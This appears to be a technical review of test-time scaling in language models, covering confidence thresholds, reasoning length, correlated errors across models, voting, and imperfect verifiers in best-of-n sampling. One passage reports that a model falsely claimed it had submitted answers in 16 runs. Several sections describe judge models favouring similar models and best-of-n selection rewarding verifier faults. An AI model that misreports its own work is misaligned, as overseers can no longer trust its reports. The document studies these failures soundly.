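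When the system accepted every answer, accuracy rose with the thinking budget. At the 0.95 threshold, it accepted only a few answers at small budgets, and those were very accurate. It accepted more answers at larger budgets, but sometimes a higher share of those were wrong. Average confidence in right answers also rose with the budget.

Jurayj and colleagues scored a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. Under that rule, answering scores better on average than refusing when the chance of being right exceeds one half. The 0.95 confidence threshold greatly improved both models' scores. With it, R1-32B scored well above the other model at large reasoning budgets, though the two were about equal when forced to answer everything. So longer reasoning can make a confidence threshold more useful. However, the test had only 30 problems, so a single one changes accuracy by more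 than three percentage points.

The same scoring can turn an apparent improvement into a loss. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with reasoning off and on, using short factual questions (SimpleQA) and questions that combine several facts (FRAMES). The scores in the table are computed from the paper's hallucination ratio, treated here as the share of all questions answered wrongly.

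| Model and task | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Right minus wrong, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | −4.4 → 26.5 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% | 4.2 → 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | −16.5 → −25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% | −8.2 → 6.9 |

On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the share of questions Gemini answered correctly by almost 10 points and the share it answered wrongly by 19. Gemini declined about 58% of the questions without reasoning and 30% with it, and wrong answers made up two thirds of the net increase in answers. Users can at least see from a refusal that the model has no answer, so replacing refusals with wrong answers is close to error laundering within a single model.

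*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning more cleanly by running the same trained Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. On average, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of problems without reasoning and 13.6% with it. But the remaining errors were more alike. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning.

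Agreement between samples was a slightly weaker signal with reasoning than without it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning lowered its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks. The larger model showed the same pattern, but the differences on individual benchmarks were too small to be conclusive.

The probability of the answer tokens, which Jurayj and colleagues used as their signal, was less stable. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to predict whether the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were right. In that combination, a high answer probability counted towards a right answer with reasoning off, but towards a wrong one with reasoning on. This reversal did not occur with the larger model. A negative weight in a combination doesn't prove that the signal is misleading on its own, but an operator who turns reasoning on should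 set the threshold again.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such failures. If a chain of reasoning commits to a hypothesis at the start, later steps tend to support it, and the model's stated confidence grows while its chance of being right stays the same. The argument assumes that the model never changes its mind. The repairs described above show that it does in many cases, so the argument applies only to the rest.

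Reading the reasoning for signs of doubt doesn't help much either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning chains from 15 models and found that training models to reason makes them admit uncertainty more often, but these admissions are often unrelated to correctness or negatively correlated with it. Long chains are more often wrong, so length is a useful signal on maths problems. In Althoubi's data, the number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on MATH-500, but not after controlling for length. Length is presumably of little use when software forces every chain to the same budget.

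One precaution is to keep the confidence the model stated before reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, since the earlier number estimates whether the model can solve the question and the later one whether this particular answer is right. A large jump between them could be a reason to recheck the answer.

### Results on the newest models

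*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) measured accuracy and confidence together on current models. The model plays a scientist who heats a plate of unknown material, fits a simulator to the temperatures and reports each property with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In 38 tasks the simulator lacks some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate, so the fit can look nearly perfect while the reported value is wrong.

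| Model | Ranges containing the truth, default | Same, more reasoning | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% (xhigh) | 3,500 → 47,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% (max) | 2,700 → 86,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% (max) | 3,300 → 19,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% (max) | 20,800 → 98,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% (thinking on) | 8,200 → 12,200 |
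| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% (thinking on) | 800 → 8,200 |

Opus 5.5 improved without giving vaguer answers. Its score on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and misses improved 28-fold, and it named the missing physics in 92% of runs instead of 35%. Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges had no effect. Length alone was not enough, since Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default and its ranges contained the truth only 38% of the time.

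This is the best evidence that longer reasoning can correct an answer and its stated confidence at the same time. It comes from one kind of laboratory problem, in which the models could run further experiments and check their beliefs against data. At the highest setting, max, Opus 5.5 also failed in a new way, using up its token allowance and submitting nothing in 33 of 198 runs. Of those runs, 16 included a false claim that it had submitted.

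The 2025 finding that extra reasoning can stop helping still holds for several open models. The Claude 5.5 results contradict the general claim that extra reasoning makes models overconfident. It is not yet known whether the newest models still lose accuracy on Gema and colleagues' counting tasks, because Weston and colleagues tested a different kind of trap.

### Which sources of error longer reasoning removes

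Longer reasoning helps most when the problem is too little skill. It also reduces random variation. With reasoning on, the larger Qwen3 model gave 334 distinct answers across MATH-500 instead of 542. But the remaining wrong answers were more likely to match each other.

Thinking longer can't give a model knowledge it lacks, although GPT-5's doubled score on SimpleQA suggests that it can help a model recall a fact it already has. Thinking longer also can't reveal what only the user knows, such as which of two open orders to cancel.

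Surprisingly, Opus 5.5 corrected many of its confident misconceptions at high effort, because the measurements contained evidence against its first answer. At the default setting, its ranges were narrow as well as wrong, so a system that escalates only low-confidence answers would have accepted most of these misconceptions. Weston and colleagues got the corrections by running every task at high effort, which cost $1.54 per run instead of $0.14.

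## Do different models make different mistakes?

When a model is consistently wrong about something, more samples repeat the error and longer reasoning only sometimes removes it. The operator can ask a different model instead. If the second model's mistakes are independent of the first's, they will rarely both be wrong, and a vote among several such models will almost always be right. Engineers tested the same idea on ordinary software forty years ago.

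### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap. The method is appealing because independent failures rarely coincide. If two programs each fail independently once in a thousand runs, they fail together once in a million.

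Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

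Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, one task was to decide whether three radar echoes lie on a straight line, and some programmers tested whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The shared faults examined first all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also warn that their result comes from one fairly small program and may not extend to others.

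### How hard cases create correlation

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this should happen. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that fail on case $x$. For language models, it is the share of some population of models that get case $x$ wrong. Now pick two answerers at random, without letting the first choice affect the second. On case $x$, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over cases gives

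$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=\big(E[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If failures were independent, the probability that both answerers fail would be $(E[\theta])^2$. The extra term is the variance of difficulty from case to case, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. This variance makes joint failures more common than independence would predict, even if the two answerers share no teacher, textbook or training data.

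Suppose each answerer fails on 5% of the easiest 80% of cases and on 50% of the other 20%. One answerer then fails $0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.5=14\%$ of the time. Two answerers both fail on $0.8\times0.05^2+0.2\times0.5^2=5.2\%$ of cases, compared with 2% if their failures were independent across all cases. When the first answerer is wrong, the second is also wrong 37% of the time ($5.2/14$), because the first failure is evidence that the case is hard.

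The usual summary of this is the error correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent answerers and 1 for answerers that always fail together. When shared difficulty is the only cause,

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]\,(1-E[\theta])},$$

which comes to 0.27 in the example. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use the same expression for repeated samples from one model. They combine it with a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of votes,

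$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0.3$, 25 votes count as $25/8.2$, or about 3, independent votes. Adding more votes can never raise this number above $1/\rho$, which here is 3.3.

The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it is only a rough guide to a vote's accuracy. For the example above, one can calculate the vote's error rate directly. The table assumes questions with two possible answers.

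| Number of voters | Error rate with shared difficulty | Error rate if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| 25 | 10.0% | Under 0.001% |

Three voters achieve most of the possible gain. On the hard cases, which are 20% of the total, the vote is wrong half the time however many voters take part, so the overall error rate can't fall below 10%. If each voter failed on those cases more than half the time, adding voters would make the result worse, for the same reason that extra samples from one model can.

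Eckhardt and Lee give an example with much more reliable programs, which fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

These formulas give averages over random picks from a population, and a particular pair can do better. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may never fail on the same case. An operator who chooses models carefully may therefore get more from a second opinion than the formulas predict.

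### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a case wrong but give different answers, and their disagreement is a warning. Knight and Leveson describe systems from the 1980s that relied on such disagreements to detect errors. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right. But if both programs produce the same wrong output, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

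Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards with many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the match rate for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The chance level is lower there because most of the questions have ten options.

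In the worked example, the second model also fails on 37% of the first one's errors. If their wrong answers match in 60% of those joint failures, the second model repeats 22% of the first one's errors. Comparing the two answers exposes the other 78%. So a second model can help detect errors even when the two models' errors are substantially correlated, provided that the operator investigates disagreements and doesn't just take a vote.

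When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' statistical fit for HELM gives a match rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One Google model and one model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

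The comparison with chance assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which exam writers try to avoid. If one wrong option attracts three quarters of the wrong answers and the other two an eighth each, two answerers with nothing else in common would choose the same option 59% of the time when both were wrong. The 60% may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the models. The cause makes little difference to an operator, because the tempting option still wins the vote.

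Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the trend among better models. If the key is wrong, the models that know the right answer all give it and are all marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that implausible reference answers created part of the apparent correlation between models on a set of estimation problems.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and coauthors, uses a related measure. Simple agreement makes any two good models look alike, because two models that are each right on 90% of questions agree on at least 80% of them even if they never make the same mistake. As Kim and colleagues describe it, Goel's measure corrects for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that a model gives to all the options. If one model puts 51% on option A and 49% on B, and another puts 49%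 on A and 51% on B, the measure can register that their probabilities are almost identical even though their top answers differ. With this measure, Goel and coauthors also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Kim and colleagues show how shared errors distort accuracy estimates when one model grades another. They took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. If the judge wrongly answers B, a weaker model that also answers B is marked correct. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An operator who uses a similar model to grade the model that receives uncertain cases is likely to underestimate its error rate.

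### A test of polling without an answer key

An operator can't tell from a match rate how well a vote will do. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting directly on tasks where no program can check the answer. The researchers used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters: one from Google's Gemma family, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. The researchers counted votes within each model and also pooled all five, for 125 votes per question.

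They compared five ways to choose an answer:

- the majority;
- the single most confident response;
- a vote weighted by stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular each model expected its answer to be;
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the voters predicted.

The last method comes from research on human crowds. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most will say yes. The few who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people will get it wrong. If 20% vote no but people expected only 8% to do so, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method correctly chooses it. The method needs a minority that knows the truth and foresees the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found such a minority among language models. The models were much better at predicting what other models would say than at judging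 whether an answer was right.

None of the five methods consistently beat a single response, whether applied within one model or across the pool of models. The table shows the range across models when taking 25 votes from each model separately at the higher randomness setting.

| Task | Questions | Single response right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exam (Humanity's Last Exam, yes/no only) | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% |
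| General facts (BoolQ) | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Common sense (Com2Sense) | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% |
| Forecasts of events after training | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% |

To see whether shared knowledge explains why models agree, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues removed the knowledge. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked models to pick A, B, C or D after reading each one. There is no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The measure, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that each model's letter preferences would produce alone:

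$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If letter preferences alone would make two models match on 30% of strings, a kappa of 0.35 means they match on about 55%. A shared preference for C can't explain the extra matches, so the models must respond to something in the strings in the same way, perhaps by choosing a letter that appears there. This shows that models share habits unrelated to facts, but the experiment doesn't measure how many errors on real questions come from them.

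### What the polling test leaves open

The paper's evidence supports its title well, but several of its tasks are a poor test of whether pooling can help. On the forecasting questions, single responses were right about half the time. A vote among independent coin tosses is also right half the time, so the result there shows missing knowledge but can't show whether the errors were correlated.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models did far worse than the 50% that guessing would give, probably because Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models of the time had failed. Voting lowers accuracy further when most models favour the wrong answer, but ordinary customer questions aren't filtered this way. The test also had only 35 questions, so each one moves accuracy by almost three points.

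The common-sense results have a different problem, because two accuracy figures for the larger gpt-oss model may not be comparable. Its single responses were right 65% of the time, but its vote was right on only 41% of questions. Both figures can be correct only if, on the questions the vote got wrong, at least 40% of the responses were right on average. Votes that close should often change when the model answers again, yet across all models the winner changed on only 1.5% of the common-sense questions between the two randomness settings.

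On the general-facts questions, the vote raised the smaller gpt-oss model from 74% to 80% and one Qwen model from 75% to 77%, and made almost no difference to the others. With 100 questions, the margin of error is 7 to 10 points either way, which is too wide to detect a modest gain.

There is a good argument that yes/no questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable. With only two options, all wrong answers match, so the wrong votes can't split. On the scattered-error question, the right answer won with 40% of the votes, which can't happen with two options. Their own analysis of maths problems illustrates the difference. For problems where the most common answer was wrong, they measured the share of wrong responses that gave that answer. Depending on the model, it was 65% to 87% on MATH, a set of competition problems,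 but only 20% to 63% on AIME, where wrong answers have far more room to scatter.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues ran a newer test with stronger models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), giving 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help.

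That is correct for an operator who already knows which model is best, because one call to Gemini scores higher than a vote that takes 15 calls. But the 15 models averaged only 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. An operator with no test questions in the field wouldn't know which model to trust, and would have gained almost ten points on average by using the vote instead of picking a model at random. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest. A vote among the best four might have done better, but Manrique and colleagues do not report one.

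The study also emphasizes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is little evidence that the group knew nearly every answer and lost some in the vote, because fifteen people guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions. A right answer from one model is also useful only if there is a way to identify it.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers infer that similar ability matters more than a common maker. But any two models that are usually right will often choose the same option, so this comparison doesn't show that Opus and Gemini make the same mistakes.

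### Choosing models and pooling their answers

If correlated errors limit the value of a pool, the operator can try to lower the correlation. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested 12 models on medical exam questions converted to yes/no form. They describe each model's error as the result of a hidden score. The model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold, and the scores of different models are correlated. The correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 within OpenAI's family and about 0.4 to 0.5 between families. These values can't be substituted for the $\rho$ in the effective-votes formula, because $\rho$ is a different correlation.

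Suppose every model has accuracy $\alpha$ and every pair has hidden correlation $\rho_h$. Even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, then leaves an error rate of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho_h}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For models that are 80% accurate, lowering the correlation from 0.75 to 0.45 reduces this floor from about 17% to about 10%.

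Real gains were much smaller. The researchers built a group one model at a time, always adding the one whose answers contributed the most new information about the truth. This method picked strong models from several families. A group of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for GPT-5-chat, the best single model. When the researchers chose for diversity with too little regard for accuracy, they brought in weak models, and the error rate never fell much below 17.3%.

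Careful selection improved on the best single model by about half a point, but required four extra calls per question. It also required thousands of questions with known answers, which Turkmen and colleagues used to learn what each pattern of answers usually meant. An operator with that much labelled data could use it in other ways, such as setting a better confidence threshold.

Pooling has a clearer advantage when the answer is a quantity. If one model estimates that a city has 50 piano tuners and another estimates 450, when the truth is 150, the geometric mean of their estimates is exactly right. Voting can't turn two wrong answers into a right one. Fortuna and Bertalanič found this contrast among 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. On estimation problems, a mixed team of five models outperformed all its members. On questions with a right and a wrong answer, mixed teams beat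 their average member but not their best one.

Mixing models was important for the estimates. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged many estimates from a single model, the error fell by only about 6%, because all of that model's estimates shared a bias that accounted for about 87% of the squared error. A second model with a bias in the opposite direction can cancel some of the first model's bias.

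For answers that can't be averaged, the model's reasoning may contain evidence that a vote discards. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, used small Llama and Qwen models in systems where several copies or roles discuss a problem before they vote. On GSM8K, a single response with written-out reasoning was right 74% of the time, and the systems with a majority vote 82% to 85%. Yang and colleagues then replaced the vote with a model that finds the step where two lines of reasoning diverge and decides which continuation is sound, and accuracy rose to 87% to 88%.

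On GSM8K, comparing the participants' reasoning recovered the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one participant was right. A majority vote gets all of these cases wrong. The model that compared the reasoning had trained on problems with known answers, which taught it to ignore how many participants supported each side. It could recover right answers only because the participants did not all make the same mistakes.

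## When does generating many answers and checking them work?

A verifier can pick out a right answer that appears in only one sample out of twenty, which a vote would discard. In best-of-n, the model generates n candidates and the system returns the one with the highest verifier score. In resampling, the model generates candidates one at a time until the verifier accepts one or the budget runs out.

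Both methods work only if at least one candidate is correct and the verifier identifies it. Generating more samples makes a correct candidate more likely but doesn't make the verifier better at recognising one.

### Three kinds of verifier

- Exact: a proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in a formal language and accepts only valid proofs. Someone first has to translate the question into that language, and the checker can't detect a bad translation.
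- Partial: unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program that fails only on untested inputs still passes.
- Learned: a reward model trained to score answers, or a language model prompted to act as a judge. It can assess answers that no program can test, but it makes mistakes of its own.

Verifiers also reject right answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems in the CodeContests dataset rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. Rejecting a right answer usually only means that the model has to generate more samples, which is less harmful than accepting a wrong answer and ending the search.

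### Having a right answer and finding it

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are long out of date. On 128 competition maths problems from MATH, the share for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. (They call this share coverage, which differs from the coverage of an accept-or-flag rule.) When voting or a reward model had to choose among the samples, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

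Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led to right answers on the easier GSM8K problems and judged over 90% of them sound. Few of these answers were therefore lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to find.

The results looked much better where tests could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o (29.6% against 24%) and cost less than a third as much. However, the same tests both chose the fix and decided whether it was right, so a wrong fix that passed counted as a success. An operator with a new bug also usually has no such tests. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that sound verifiers exist in only a few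 domains, and that in most others, verifiers score a stand-in for correctness that a wrong answer can also satisfy.

### The ceiling on accepted answers

Suppose a sample is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A sample is then right and accepted with probability $p$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. So an accepted answer is right with probability

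$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. Each new sample has the same chance of being a wrong answer that passes, however many the verifier has already rejected. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general version for several models and imperfect verifiers. In the simple case, the probability of returning a right answer within $n$ samples is

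$$\frac{p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big),\qquad s=p+(1-p)f .$$

More samples raise only the second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. The table shows results for a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers.

| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Right after 10 samples | Wrong after 10 samples | Nothing accepted after 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
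| 60% | 94% | 93.7% | 6.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 71% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 34% | 27.3% | 51.8% | 20.9% |

Flagged cases have a low $p$, so the same verifier is least trustworthy on them. The verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by $1/f$, which here is ten, so odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 10 to 19. In the bottom row, ten samples and a fairly strict verifier leave more than half of the flagged cases with a wrong answer and no flag. For 94% of accepted answers in that row to be right, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 285.

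With an exact verifier, $f$ is zero and the ceiling is 100%, so the advice to generate more samples is correct. Even when $p$ is 5%, sixty samples include at least one right answer 95% of the time.

Holding $f$ fixed across the three rows probably makes learned verifiers look better than they are. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used a reward model that scores each reasoning step to steer an older Llama model through MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 43.8% to 65.4%, but the gains were weaker on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, which they attribute to less reliable scores on those problems.

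### When more attempts do harm

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often a verifier accepts wrong programs on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger extended test sets determined whether the accepted programs were correct. The researchers drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP from models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command.

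The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several weak models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models couldn't match a single GPT-4o attempt with any number of samples. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution that also converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

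Stroebl and colleagues then gave 1 point for each correct program, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the check, and gave 0 for each task with no passing program. They deducted nothing for computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

Even free attempts can do harm, because the model soon solves the easy tasks and later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Every sample from a given task has the same chance of passing wrongly, but on hard tasks $p$ is low, so an accepted answer is less likely to be right. Suppose half the tasks have a $p$ of 60% and half a $p$ of 5%, with $f$ at 10% on both. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 83% of the time. This falls to 73% on the second attempt, 61% on the third and 49% on the fourth.

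The operator can use these figures to decide when to stop. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its probability of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. When $c = 1$, the limit is 50%, so the operator should stop after three attempts and leave the case flagged. When $c = 4$, the limit is 80%, so only the first attempt is worthwhile.

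The share of wrong acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit on attempts was often far higher for those models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed samples that Stroebl and colleagues had made public, from 17 models on HumanEval and 10 on MBPP. Iyengar reports $f$, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises as models improve. On HumanEval it was 1.5% for the small Vicuna-7B model and 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues report a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve.

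The ceiling formula shows how both can be true. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time with an $f$ of 1.5%, and another is right 90% of the time with an $f$ of 31%. Accepted answers are right 88% of the time for the first model and 97% for the second. The better model makes far fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more likely to pass. An operator who switches to a newer model therefore has to measure $f$ again, even if the tests stay the same.

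### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In mathematics, checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers step by step. The solutions came from Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models on problems from MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. The readers rejected a solution if it skipped essential steps, made an unjustified assumption, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. They ignored slips that did not affect the answer.

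Accuracy generally rose with more samples, whether solutions were graded by final answer or read in full, but a gap remained between the two measures. A larger share of right answers came from faulty solutions on harder problems. Faulty solutions were also more common when any right answer among the samples counted than when a reward model picked one. So counts of solvable problems, such as Brown and colleagues', may include some that the model can't really solve. Brown and colleagues' reading of GSM8K solutions doesn't contradict this, because those are grade-school problems.

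Whether this is an error depends on what the operator needs. Two mistakes that cancel out don't matter to a customer who only wants the total on an invoice, but they do matter to an engineer who will reuse the calculation with other inputs. A second model may not catch the problem, since GPT-4o was poor at spotting these flaws in the same study. The study included no models trained to reason at length, so its rates may not apply to current models.

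### How hard selection rewards a verifier's faults

Another weakness of best-of-n is that it returns the candidate with the highest score, which may be high because of a scoring mistake rather than because the answer is good. This becomes more likely as the system compares more candidates.

Suppose 1% of a model's candidates are wrong but outscore every right answer because they contain something the verifier badly overrates, such as a confident invented citation. The chance of getting at least one such candidate is 4% among 4 candidates, 63% among 100, and 99% among 500. Best-of-n returns such a candidate whenever one is present, so accuracy eventually collapses as n grows, even though the model is no worse. A system that picks at random among all candidates above a threshold would rarely return one.

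Iyengar proves the general result that, as n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of right answers among the very highest-scoring candidates, and the verifier's average accuracy over all candidates no longer matters. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which best-of-n's average reward may stop growing with n when the verifier is imperfect.

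Iyengar used answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, returning the answer with the top Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a method in which model judges accept or reject each candidate. On the science questions of GPQA, the top-scored answer was right only about 43% of the time, while a single judge call per candidate achieved 46% to 49%. This comparison doesn't show why the top-scored answers were wrong. They may have exploited faults in the score, or the score may simply be poor on science questions. To tell which, one would need to track accuracy as the number of candidates grows and inspect the top-scored answers.

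### Choosing the model that checks

When no program can test the answer, the operator has to choose a model to judge it. The cheapest choice is the model that wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checks by another model from the same family and by a model from a different family. The study covered 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines and nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to factual recall. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them and labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

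The researchers took the share of accepted answers that were correct (the ceiling from the formula above) and subtracted the solver's own accuracy, $p$. The difference predicted the real gains when they ran resampling with 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts.

On average, checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, somewhat more when the verifier came from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's mistakes the verifier accepted. This fits the evidence that related models share errors.

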